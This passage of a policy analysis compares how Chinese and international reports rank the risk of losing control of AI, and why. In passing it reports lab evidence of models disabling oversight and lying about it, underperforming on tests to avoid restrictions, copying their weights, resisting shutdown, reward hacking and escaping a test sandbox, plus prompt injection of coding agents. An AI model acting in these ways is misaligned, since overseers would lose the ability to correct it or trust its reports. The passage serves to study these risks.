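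- **Agents:** the eight standards in the spring 2026 report were proposals.

These include no comparable standard specifically for circuit breakers or one-click control. A company could say its model has an off-switch without showing that the switch works during a task.

Regulators can also weaken a proposed requirement before it becomes binding. A December 2025 draft rule on AI companions would have required a person to take over in high-risk situations, such as when a user talked about suicide. In the final version, issued in April 2026, the internet regulator and four other agencies ask companies only to take "necessary intervention measures" and contact a guardian or emergency contact. Concordia AI thinks the officials removed requirements that companies would have struggled to meet on a large scale. The rule did not address loss of control, but requiring constant human supervision of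 AI agents would be even more expensive.

In another set of rules from April 2026, the industry ministry and nine other institutions require companies, universities and research institutes to have ethics committees review AI projects before they begin. Certain high-risk projects also need a further expert review. A committee could ask whether a planned agent would shut down when told to, but whether committees do so may depend on supporting standards that CAICT and another state institute still had to write.

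National legislation is less advanced. Lawmakers have added a clause on AI to the Cybersecurity Law, but it creates no new binding obligations for developers. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft.

Legal scholars have also published draft AI laws. A draft that Nanjing University released in April 2026 would ban AI uses that harm national security, support terrorism, manipulate minors or involve large-scale unlawful surveillance. These bans all concern what people do with AI, and Concordia AI's summary of the draft lists no ban on building a system that its developers can't control. In the same month, two articles in state media argued against passing a comprehensive AI law because the technology was changing too fast.

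## How do the International AI Safety Report and other syntheses order the same risks?

None of the main international syntheses of AI risk puts loss of control first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* covers it sixth of eight risks but doesn't rank them. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda that several Chinese scientists helped lead, covers it last among seven policy areas. A European code for AI developers lists it second of four risks. The World Economic Forum ranks risks but has no separate entry for loss of control.

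Loss of control is still more prominent in these documents than in most Chinese reports, because their lists of risks are short and nearly all of them include it. The documents also contain little about subjects that Chinese regulators treat as central, such as politically forbidden content.

### Who writes the International AI Safety Report

Governments at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 wanted a shared scientific account of advanced AI, and Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio to chair the work. An interim version of the report came out in May 2024 and the first full edition in January 2025, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* notice. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published the second edition in February 2026. It covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task, and makes no policy recommendations.

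Twenty-nine countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel. The countries include China but not the United States. An earlier UK government document, *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety expert advisory panel members*, lists Zeng Yi as China's nominee. He later co-led the World Internet Conference's safety report. Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University are among the International AI Safety Report's senior advisers.

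However, the panel gives only technical feedback, and the writers decide what goes in. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI is the only writer listed with a Chinese organisation. "Western" therefore fairly describes most of the authors, but not the group of governments behind the report.

### Where loss of control falls

The International AI Safety Report sorts risks by their source. Malicious use involves someone using AI to cause harm deliberately. Malfunctions occur when the system fails or acts against people's intentions. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy.

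| Class | Risk, in the report's order | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | AI-generated content and criminal activity | 5 |
| Malicious use | Influence and manipulation | 7 |
| Malicious use | Cyberattacks | 7 |
| Malicious use | Biological and chemical risks | 7 |
| Malfunctions | Reliability challenges | 5 |
| Malfunctions | Loss of control | 8 |
| Systemic risks | Labour market impacts | 5 |
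| Systemic risks | Risks to human autonomy | 7 |

The page counts are approximate because they run from the start of one section to the start of the next. Loss of control has the longest section, but only by a page, and malicious use takes up about half of the total. The sections follow the classification, so their order is no better a guide to priority than the order in TC260's framework.

The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) defines loss of control narrowly, as one or more AI systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. A delivery robot that takes a wrong turn could count as loss of control under the Tsinghua CISS glossary, but the International AI Safety Report would treat it as a reliability problem. The report also puts weapons knowledge under malicious use, whereas TC260 has described the spread of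 that knowledge as a loss of control.

The international report's section on loss of control leaves out "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they lose control without any system resisting them. The report partly covers similar scenarios under human autonomy, the last of its eight risks. These scenarios are close to the wider idea of human control that Rebecca Arcesati found in the Communist Party's theory journal, so a reader looking for an equivalent would have to read both sections.

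Active loss of control can happen only if an AI system can undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people deploy it somewhere that gives it the opportunity. For example, a customer service chatbot without access to cloud servers can't copy itself onto them, whatever its aims.

The evidence on ability comes mostly from laboratories:

- Researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done.
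- In other experiments, models scored lower than usual on tests of their abilities after learning that high scores would lead to restrictions.
- In at least one study, a model copied code and weights to new servers after researchers had presented them as its own.

These models lost track of their progress on long tasks and couldn't reliably complete some steps needed for self-replication, such as passing the identity checks that cloud companies require.

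On the second condition, the report explains how a system can acquire unintended aims. In one experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location, because it had learned to reach that place rather than to find the coin.

The International AI Safety Report concludes that current systems lack the abilities needed for loss of control. It uses evidence published before December 2025, when the length of tasks that agents could complete had been doubling about every seven months. Its statement that long autonomous operation was "not yet feasible" is therefore the part most likely to be out of date.

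### How the report handles expert disagreement

The report gives no probability for loss of control. Some experts think catastrophic outcomes are implausible, either because AI will never develop the necessary abilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Others think even human extinction is plausible. Bengio, Clare and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and where people will deploy it.

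This is useful because it shows what evidence could change someone's mind. For example, an expert who trusts monitoring should become more worried if models learn to hide their plans from monitors. But the section doesn't report how many experts hold each view, so readers can't tell whether opinion is evenly divided.

CAICT and the International AI Safety Report judge loss of control similarly, although CAICT's medium-low priority sounds far more dismissive. Like CAICT, the International AI Safety Report describes a potentially extreme harm that may need "substantial advance preparation", though it calls the likelihood uncertain rather than low. The main differences are that CAICT turned its judgement into a priority level and that the International AI Safety Report has better evidence, including a range of tests for deception and sabotage.

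### What disappeared after 2025

The 2025 edition covered 13 risks. It listed much the same malicious uses as the 2026 edition. It classed reliability problems, bias and loss of control as malfunctions. The systemic risks were effects on jobs, a global divide in AI research and development, market concentration, environmental damage, loss of privacy and copyright infringement.

The 2026 International AI Safety Report drops the previous edition's separate sections on bias, the research divide, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, and adds one on human autonomy. As a result, loss of control moved from seventh of 13 risks to sixth of eight. Its larger share of the list doesn't mean that concern about it grew.

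Bengio explains in a foreword that the team narrowed the report to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities to complement broader assessments, including the work of a new United Nations panel. A footnote lists bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of topics the earlier edition covered, but it doesn't mention the research divide.

The report still discusses inequality between countries, but only in scattered passages. Over half of working-age people in the United Arab Emirates and Singapore use AI, compared with under 10% in many lower-income economies. The labour section cites an estimate that AI could raise economic growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. In another foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, links AI safety to inclusion and fair access to computing power.

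Fudan's complaint that Western-led work overlooks poorer countries therefore applies more strongly to the 2026 edition than to the previous one. The narrower scope also makes data security look less important in the international report than it would in a general survey of AI risks.

### The Singapore Consensus

In May 2026, more than 100 scientists, company representatives and officials from 13 countries met in Singapore to agree on priorities for technical safety research. The meeting produced *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

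Chinese institutions had a larger role in this synthesis than in the International AI Safety Report. Five of the 14 steering committee members work for them: Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua, Andrew Yao of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory and Brian Tse of Concordia AI. One of the three lead writers, Oskar Galeev, is also from Concordia AI. The other contributors include two CAICT employees and staff from Fudan, Huawei, Alibaba and Ant Group.

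A summary for policymakers groups the research into seven areas:

1. Cyber misuse
2. Biological and chemical security
3. Child safety and image-based abuse
4. Mental health and consumer protection
5. AI agents in the economy
6. Open-weight models
7. Loss of control and oversight of automated AI development

The areas aren't explicitly ranked by importance, and the executive summary gives loss of control more prominence. It names three research priorities as critical after the past year's developments: the growth of misuse, the safety of powerful open-weight models, and better ways to test and control AI that resists oversight. It calls this resistance "a major challenge to safety testing in practice" and an early warning of loss of control.

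A section on assessing loss of control proposes breaking the problem into parts. Researchers would measure separately whether a system can copy itself, resist shutdown, acquire money and computing power, or improve the software around it, as well as how often it uses these abilities and why. This avoids one weakness of Jia and colleagues' method because it doesn't need a record of past disasters. But Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues warn that such tests provide evidence about components and don't show that current systems could cause a full loss of control. They call the assessment "more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science".

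They also discuss the risk that people might deliberately release highly autonomous agents, a cause that fits awkwardly into most taxonomies, and report fears that such agents could become a goal-oriented "invasive species in cyberspace". Some existing agents have earned cryptocurrency to pay for their own operation. If an agent like this did what its creator intended, it wouldn't be misaligned with its creator, but nobody might be able to stop it.

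The seven areas do not include the AI divide or employment. The paper covers only technical safety research, although it recommends studying AI's effects on people whom current research overlooks, including an estimated 6.8 billion who don't use generative AI.

### Four risks in the European code

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, has a more practical purpose. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter, which applies to the most advanced models, specifies four systemic risks:

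- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

The European code doesn't rank the four risks, and developers who sign its safety chapter commit to assessing all of them. Loss of control therefore has the same formal status as help with weapons. By contrast, China's national standard for generative AI services doesn't list loss of control. A developer can decline to sign the European code and show compliance another way, but the AI Act would still require it to assess and reduce systemic risks.

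However, the Chinese standard applies to ordinary public chatbots, while the European safety chapter covers a small number of powerful models. The voluntary framework from Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI is a closer Chinese equivalent to the European chapter, and it also has four main categories.

The International AI Safety Report uses "systemic" for risks that result from widespread use, and it classifies loss of control as a malfunction. Bengio, Clare and colleagues point out that EU law uses "systemic" for risks of large-scale harm, so the different labels for loss of control don't reflect a disagreement about it.

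### A survey that does rank risks

The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* ranks 33 risks of all kinds, from war to pollution. The ranking is based on the Forum's August and September 2025 survey of people in business, government, universities and other organisations.

| Risk | Rank for 2026 | Rank over two years | Rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation and disinformation | 5 | 2 | 4 |
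| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8 | 30 | 5 |

AI ranks eighth for 2026 and 30th over two years, but the rankings measure different things. For 2026, respondents chose a single top risk, and 4% chose AI. The longer-term ranks depend on how severe respondents expect each risk to be. AI could rank fairly high on the first measure and low on the second if that 4% considered it the greatest danger and most of the others expected little harm from it soon.

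The World Economic Forum suggests that harm from AI may rank low over two years because respondents see it as relatively distant or count it under other risks, such as armed conflict and misinformation. If they count it under other risks, the ranking understates concern about AI. For example, a respondent who fears deepfakes could have put them under misinformation.

In the World Economic Forum's survey, "adverse outcomes of AI" rises further than any other risk between the two-year and ten-year lists. CAICT's assessment follows a similar pattern. But the Forum's survey doesn't show how respondents would rank loss of control, because its AI category is much broader. The Forum discusses AI's possible effects on jobs, societies and global security.

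### The United Nations panel and what Fudan took from it

In July 2026, a panel of 40 scientists issued the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Bengio co-chairs the panel with the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa. The two Chinese members are Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud, and Song Haitao, president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute.

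The panel presents its main evidence under eight themes, three of which concern the concentration of AI development, uneven results across countries and languages, and the AI divide. Loss of control is the first point under the sixth theme, on AI agents. The panel writes that current oversight can't adequately manage the growing risk, partly because nobody can reliably detect when a model is hiding its abilities or intentions.

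This order differs from the International AI Safety Report's even though Bengio leads both documents, so the chair's own concerns don't fully determine how much space each risk gets. His role in all three documents, including the Singapore Consensus, is a reason not to treat their warnings about loss of control as fully independent.

Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance published commentaries on both reports. The first, *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (Liu and Yuan, 2026), came out in February. Its title stresses the "balance between risks and opportunities", although the international report concentrates on risks. The short English notice includes the question of whether the world has become safer since 2025 but mentions no particular risk.

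The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's July commentary, *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026), praises the panel for placing the Global South "at the center of governance". It mentions loss of control once, in a list of problems with agents that also includes cyberattacks and manipulation of public opinion. It reports that models may deceive testers or recognise tests, but omits the panel's evidence that AI systems violated safety instructions in order to avoid shutdown.

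Fudan's commentary also reports selectively on who holds power over AI. The panel counted 59 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. The commentary gives only the American figure and notes that it is more than half of the total. Leaving out China's figure makes the divide look like one between the United States and everyone else, when the full count puts both countries far ahead. The commentary also omits the panel's warning that concentrated AI power could enable "authoritarian capture".

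The centre then lists subjects that deserve more work, including public computing power, energy use, workers' incomes, export controls on chips and liability for damage by agents. Loss of control isn't on this list. The centre does call for more independent testing because, it argues, companies can't be left to assess agents by themselves. Such testing would help to detect models that resist oversight. Later that month Jiang Tianjiao, a research fellow at the centre, made a similar selection in an article about the World AI Conference, stressing data security, cyber risks and the development gap.

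### Risk by risk

| Risk | Chinese reports | *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Other international documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Medium-low priority for CAICT; in all three of TC260's risk classes by 2026 | Sixth of eight, with the longest section | Last of seven areas in Singapore; second of four in the European code; first point on agents for the UN panel |
| Weapons and cyber misuse | Main concern of many security scholars; TC260 has treated weapons knowledge as a loss of control | Third and fourth of eight | First two areas in Singapore; two of the four European risks |
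| Political content | First group of risks in the national standard | No equivalent; influence and manipulation is second of eight | Manipulation in the European code; misinformation second over two years for the World Economic Forum |
| Data and privacy | Separate laws; one of China Unicom's four risk classes | No section of its own since 2025 | Privacy appears under human rights for the UN panel; not one of the four European risks |
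| AI divide | Nearly half of Fudan's trends report | No section of its own since 2025 | A theme of its own for the UN panel; not an area in Singapore |
| Employment | Among TC260's derivative risks; one of several security risks in Fudan's trends report | Seventh of eight | Unemployment from any cause 13th over two years for the World Economic Forum |

Chinese and international sources agree most clearly on weapons and cyber misuse. The Singapore authors report that AI has surpassed PhD-level experts on some tests of skills relevant to biological and chemical misuse, and CISS scholars base their warnings on similar evidence. Both sides also warn about attacks on AI agents. The United Nations panel cites research in which attackers hid instructions in documents or code and tricked coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. TC260 warns about the same weakness in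 its discussion of attackers hijacking agents' goals.

The Chinese reports and the International AI Safety Report both place job losses among the wider social effects of AI, but the international report covers them in more detail. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. National studies from Denmark and the United States found no effect on total employment, but other research found less work for young people in the most exposed occupations.

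#### Content security and manipulation

Chinese content security partly overlaps with what international authors call manipulation or disinformation. Both include deepfakes and false stories that could cause panic. The survey behind the World Economic Forum's ranking defines misinformation in terms a Chinese official might recognise, including false information that shifts opinion "towards distrust in facts and authority" (quoted in Carrier Management, 2026).

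The main difference is whether the content has to be false or deceptive. Suppose a chatbot accurately describes a protest that the authorities don't want discussed. Its answer could fail a Chinese content test for harming national security or the country's image. The answer wouldn't be misinformation under the survey's definition, because it is true, and it wouldn't be manipulation unless the chatbot used the facts to mislead or pressure someone.

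A government could secretly use thousands of AI accounts to make its policies look popular. The United Nations panel calls this "synthetic consensus" and treats it as a danger to public institutions. Chinese content rules mainly protect the state and society from harmful output, so they are less likely to catch persuasion that favours the government.

The Chinese and international documents differ in their political concerns. The international documents don't treat criticism of a ruling party as an AI risk. China's main official risk lists include little about the UN panel's concern that AI helps governments monitor whole populations, although Chinese legal scholars have proposed limits on unlawful surveillance and the improper expansion of public power.

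Some shared concerns are easy to miss because of their labels. Singapore treats sexual images of children as a separate policy area, while China's national standard puts pornography under violations of "core socialist values". A reader who dismissed that whole category as censorship would miss one of the harms that Western and Chinese experts agree on.

### Do Western syntheses put loss of control first?

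Chinese and foreign observers often contrast a Western focus on catastrophe with a Chinese focus on practical harms. CAICT has made a similar point about safety tests, and Arcesati about Western debate. Even if both are right, the contrast may not apply to the syntheses, which have to cover a wider range of risks than a single test or public debate.

The best evidence for the claim is the length of the section on loss of control in the International AI Safety Report. It is three pages longer than the first section on misuse and one page longer than any other misuse section, which is a small lead. The European code also lists loss of control as one of only four risks, but gives it no priority over the other three.

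The International AI Safety Report and the European code both treat loss of control as a separate, serious risk. It is one of eight risks in the report and one of four in the code, compared with one of nearly thirty in version 2.0 of TC260's framework. This comparison needs care because the length of a list depends on how finely it divides the risks, as with the 31 risks in China's national standard.

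The international documents tend to list deliberate misuse first. The International AI Safety Report and the Singapore policy areas both begin with it, and the European code begins with weapons. The order could be conventional, but the executive summary of the Singapore Consensus also lists the growth of misuse incidents first among its critical research priorities. Chinese security scholars similarly emphasize misuse.

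## Why do Chinese and Western reports order the risks differently?

The rankings differ mainly because institutions with different duties write the reports for different readers. Scoring methods widen the gap by giving lower scores to risks that haven't happened yet. Chinese experts' own beliefs probably matter too, but there is much less evidence about them.

The main international syntheses don't put loss of control first either, so the gap is smaller than it first appears, though they treat it as a separate risk more often than Chinese reports do. Chinese authors know of some foreign research, so unawareness alone doesn't explain the difference. Besides the shutdown tests, CAICT's January 2026 guide draws on a German centre's paper about bypassing safeguards, as ChinAI notes.

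### Reports rank what their readers can act on

If the order depends on the audience, an institution should weigh risks differently for different readers. CAICT's two reports fit this. Its scheme for governance priorities ranks loss of control, but its guide for companies only suggests exploring tests of autonomy. A coal company can restrict what its scheduling software does, but it has little influence over the goals of a model that another company trained.

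Fudan's report on global governance doesn't fit this pattern. Its translators dropped two references to loss of control from the English edition, which should stress that risk more if foreigners care more about it.

Loss of control doesn't always rank low in documents written for industry. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, published a sample safety framework for an imaginary developer of frontier models. Loss of control is one of the framework's four main risks, because METR took most of the content from a draft of the European code. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI also wrote for frontier developers and made loss of control one of four categories. Chinese and Western lists look alike when they are written for the same kind of company. This is good evidence that differences in audience help explain the different rankings, although Concordia AI's close contact with foreign researchers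 could also account for the similarity.

### Scoring a risk that has no history

Giving more weight to risks that are likely now should lower the rank of loss of control in any country. The study of 523 incidents by Jia and colleagues supports this, since most of its cases came from outside China and the categories drawn from them did not include loss of control. The time frame has a similar effect in the World Economic Forum's international survey, where AI ranks far higher as a risk over ten years than over two.

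An expert who sees a 1% chance of losing control of AI within two years and a 20% chance within twenty could honestly call the risk a low priority in a report covering the next two years and a high priority in one covering the next twenty.

Chinese authors who set red lines don't need to estimate likelihood, and they rank loss of control much higher. The method therefore seems to matter more than the country. But the method may partly reflect what the authors already believed, since someone who fears an unprecedented disaster is unlikely to pick a formula based on past incidents.

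Chinese institutions can act quickly to keep an AI agent under control when the danger is present and people are already using the agent, as the official response to OpenClaw shows. OpenClaw is an agent that people install on their own computers. According to AI Safety in China, the Ministry of State Security and the computer emergency centre CNCERT both issued warnings. A "safe lobster farming manual", named after the agent's mascot, got more than a million views on one social network. TC260 then drafted a practice guide covering everything from installation to removal, and the industry alliance began security tests.

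### Has concern followed Chinese capability?

In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group attributes the change during 2026 to the progress of Chinese models. She argues that while they lagged, decision makers saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought regulating applications was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, leaders' language on safety has become more forward-looking.

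Lu's argument allows for two motives. Officials may see the danger as more immediate for China, in which case they would probably require tests of Chinese developers. Or they may want to look like credible global leaders. Lu notes that more than 200 AI researchers and former heads of state signed a call for red lines in 2025, and thinks China has a growing incentive to show such people, and the markets where it competes, that it shares their concerns. If reputation is the motive, officials' speeches would probably change faster than domestic rules.

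Speeches have so far changed faster than the rules, but the rules have changed too. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) describes guidelines on AI agents, issued jointly in May by the internet regulator and other bodies. The guidelines require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and name "operational loss of control" as a security risk.

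The timing only partly fits Lu's explanation. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, could match the agentic abilities of models such as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. By August its successor was nearly as good at hacking as American AI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Xi's speech came between the two reports, and version 3.0 of TC260's framework followed in September. But in 2024 TC260 had already described AI competing with humans for control, and in 2025 it had adopted its principle on preventing loss of control. Lu could reply that China began to catch up around the start of 2025 through DeepSeek's models. That would explain the 2025 principle but not the 2024 passage.

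Concern also rose in the United States, where companies were already at the frontier, so catching up can't explain it there. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) describes a series of Silicon Valley executives warning that September that advanced AI could escape human control. The behavior of the newest models is a more likely cause of their alarm. Chinese officials had access to much of the same evidence, and TC260 cites some of it in version 3.0.

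The Straits Times reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around the British AI Security Institute's restrictions on its test environment. This gave Chinese officials an example from their own industry. A much weaker model probably couldn't have done it, which is why it's so hard to separate rising capability from new evidence of danger.

### Laboratories that treat safety as compliance

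Capability alone does not determine how much a company worries about loss of control. In Asia Society's account of the 2026 World AI Conference, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that leading Chinese laboratories mostly treated safety as compliance and that developers already find the existing rules burdensome. Loss of control is largely absent from the laboratories' priorities, though some safety institutions are paying it more attention.

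*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) cites a comparison of more than 40 American and Chinese policy documents. The comparison found that American laboratories defined dangerous capabilities and tested for them, while Chinese laboratories acknowledged the practice but hadn't systematically adopted it.

This attitude makes sense for a company that has to pass a content test but not a shutdown test. We can't infer from it what the company's engineers think. Several people at the conference told Graylin that American chip restrictions were partly to blame, because laboratories short of computing power have less of it available for testing. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for Chinese companies, which were asking Washington to remove them from its sanctions and export control lists.

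Some laboratories do go further. The October 2026 issues of AI Safety in China cover ByteDance's new safety department and DeepSeek's work on reward hacking, in which agents cheat to get their rewards. Reward hacking is a form of misalignment, but an agent that fakes its results is also a bad product, so DeepSeek would have a reason to fix it even if nobody there worried about losing control of AI.

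Graylin also expects proposals about loss of control to gain less support in China than joint work against misuse. This may be because Western proposals on loss of control often require a country to slow its own laboratories, while cooperation against terrorists doesn't.

Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference, is more hopeful. He sees a major change since 2025 and says Shanghai AI Laboratory increasingly treats safety as an engineering problem, not just a matter of content moderation and compliance. The two accounts are compatible because Graylin mainly describes companies and regulators, while Triolo mainly describes research institutes. Triolo also finds little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand to test a company's model before release. The people most interested in loss of control may therefore have little power over the companies building the most capable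 models.

### Institutional duties and political limits

Chinese institutions also rank the risks differently from each other, as we would expect if an institution's duties shape its ranking. The internet regulator's filing system stresses political content, Tsinghua CISS stresses threats that cross borders, and Fudan's centre stresses the AI divide. State Security Minister Chen Yixin warned in September 2026 that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. All four work under the same Party, so the political system alone can't explain why their priorities differ.

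An institution can have a duty to control content and still take loss of control seriously. TC260 works under the internet regulator's guidance and has given loss of control more weight in each version of its framework. Political control has not loosened as models have become more capable. When HRIC (2026), a human rights organisation, asked Kimi K3 to evaluate Xi Jinping and to explain what happened in China on 4 June 1989, the model avoided answering.

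Authors may also leave out some of what they think. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* argues that Chinese experts generally avoid contradicting Party guidelines but have considerable freedom on subjects where the leadership hasn't settled on a view. Loss of control seems to have been one of those subjects. Concordia AI reports that Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned that summer, a year before Xi's speech in Shanghai, that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself. Political limits therefore don't explain well why reports before the speech said so little about loss of control. Since the speech, authors may feel pressure to mention it even if they don't expect it.

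The limits on what Chinese experts can say seem tighter for remedies than for risks. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of frontier AI and continued restrictions on chip sales to China. Two days later, China's Foreign Ministry accused him of fearmongering, according to The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026). The same day, TC260 released version 3.0, which itself warns about loss of control. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia told The News International that China would not accept a pause shaped by American companies because it treats AI as a "core sovereignty capability". A Chinese expert who opposes a slowdown may therefore still think the danger is real.

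### What Chinese students and researchers believe

Anonymous surveys show what people believe better than official reports do. Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities from 18 to 20 April 2024, through online platforms open only to current students. They compared the results with American polls from 2022 and 2023.

| Question | Chinese students | American adults |
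|---|---|---|
| Will AI do more good than harm? | 80% agreed | 35% saw more benefits than drawbacks |
| Could AI threaten the human race? | 17% agreed, 64% disagreed | 44% thought AI was very or somewhat likely to cause extinction |
| Should the world pause large AI systems for at least six months? | 35% for, 43% against | 58–61% for, 19–23% against |
| Will AI become more intelligent than people? | 50% agreed | 67% thought it at least moderately likely |
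| Where does AI rank among possible causes of human extinction? | Last | Last |

The Chinese students were less worried than the Americans, which supports the explanation that the reports differ because beliefs about AI differ. But the questions and dates weren't the same, and students at two elite universities aren't comparable with American adults as a whole. Both groups ranked AI last among possible causes of extinction, behind dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics, so they differed more in how much they worried than in how they ranked AI against other dangers.

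When Corvino and Li asked which AI risk was the most concerning, 27% of the students put surveillance or loss of privacy first. Existential risk got the second-most first-place votes, and came third, after misinformation, when Corvino and Li combined the full rankings. Most Chinese reports rank loss of control lower than that. Many students apparently thought AI was unlikely to threaten humanity but that the danger would be very serious if it did, much as CAICT concluded.

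The surveillance result also bears on political limits. If the students had the government in mind, they were willing to name a danger that official authors tend to leave out, but they may have been thinking of companies. The answers were anonymous, but students gave their WeChat IDs to receive payment, so some may have been cautious.

There is less evidence about researchers' views. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is an interview study about whether AI could rapidly improve itself. Participants who knew Chinese research communities reported widespread scepticism there. A professor from China said Chinese companies mostly want to use AI to make money and don't think about AI taking over the world. The study calls such international comparisons speculative because it had so little data.

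Several European participants, particularly those from Germany and Britain, were also sceptical about loss of control, yet the European code gives it a prominent place. Researchers' doubts therefore don't necessarily lead to documents that neglect the risk.

Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports a similar result from a survey with thousands of written answers. Only 3% of the AI researchers were most worried about out-of-control AI threatening human existence, and it wasn't among the top ten concerns. The question asked for their greatest worry, so others may have ranked it second or third. Still, the attention that the International AI Safety Report gives to loss of control may depend partly on who leads and commissions the report, and less on what the average researcher outside China thinks.

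Prominent Chinese scientists hold different views on AI risk. Logogram describes three who have spoken often about safety, mostly in Chinese and to Chinese audiences, so their warnings probably aren't meant to impress foreigners. One, Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause but expects AGI only around 2045. Someone with that forecast could take loss of control seriously and still give it a low priority today. Another, Zhang Bo of Tsinghua, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of still-rudimentary machines, but his immediate concerns were biased algorithms and deepfakes. Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI security products, which gives him a reason to stress present dangers.

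Other senior figures put progress first. At a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026, Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulation should aim to make AI trustworthy without holding it back. *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) takes the remarks from a South China Morning Post report. Gao was objecting to regulation that holds AI back, which doesn't show how likely he thinks loss of control is.

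### Where the explanations overlap

An institution's mandate, audience and method can each lead it to rank loss of control lower, even if every author privately fears that risk. CAICT, for example, belongs to the industry ministry, writes partly for companies, and scores risks by likelihood and maturity, each of which would lower the ranking.

Rising capability mainly explains change over time, so it is compatible with the other four explanations. Better Chinese models would raise the likelihood and maturity scores in CAICT's scheme even if its method and political instructions stayed the same. CAICT could test the explanations by repeating its November 2025 rating with the same criteria, using what models did in 2026. If loss of control stayed at medium-low, the authors' beliefs or their mandate would become a more likely explanation than the method.

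We can't tell from the public record whether authors who work for the state are expressing their beliefs or following a mandate, because a sincere sceptic and a cautious employee could write the same report. CAICT's beliefs are also hard to separate from its method, because its ranking uses its low estimate of near-term likelihood, which is itself an opinion about the future. Evidence about beliefs is limited, since Corvino and Li surveyed students two years before the events of 2026, and the interview study relied on a few people who knew Chinese researchers. We would learn more about beliefs from an anonymous survey of engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai than from another official report.
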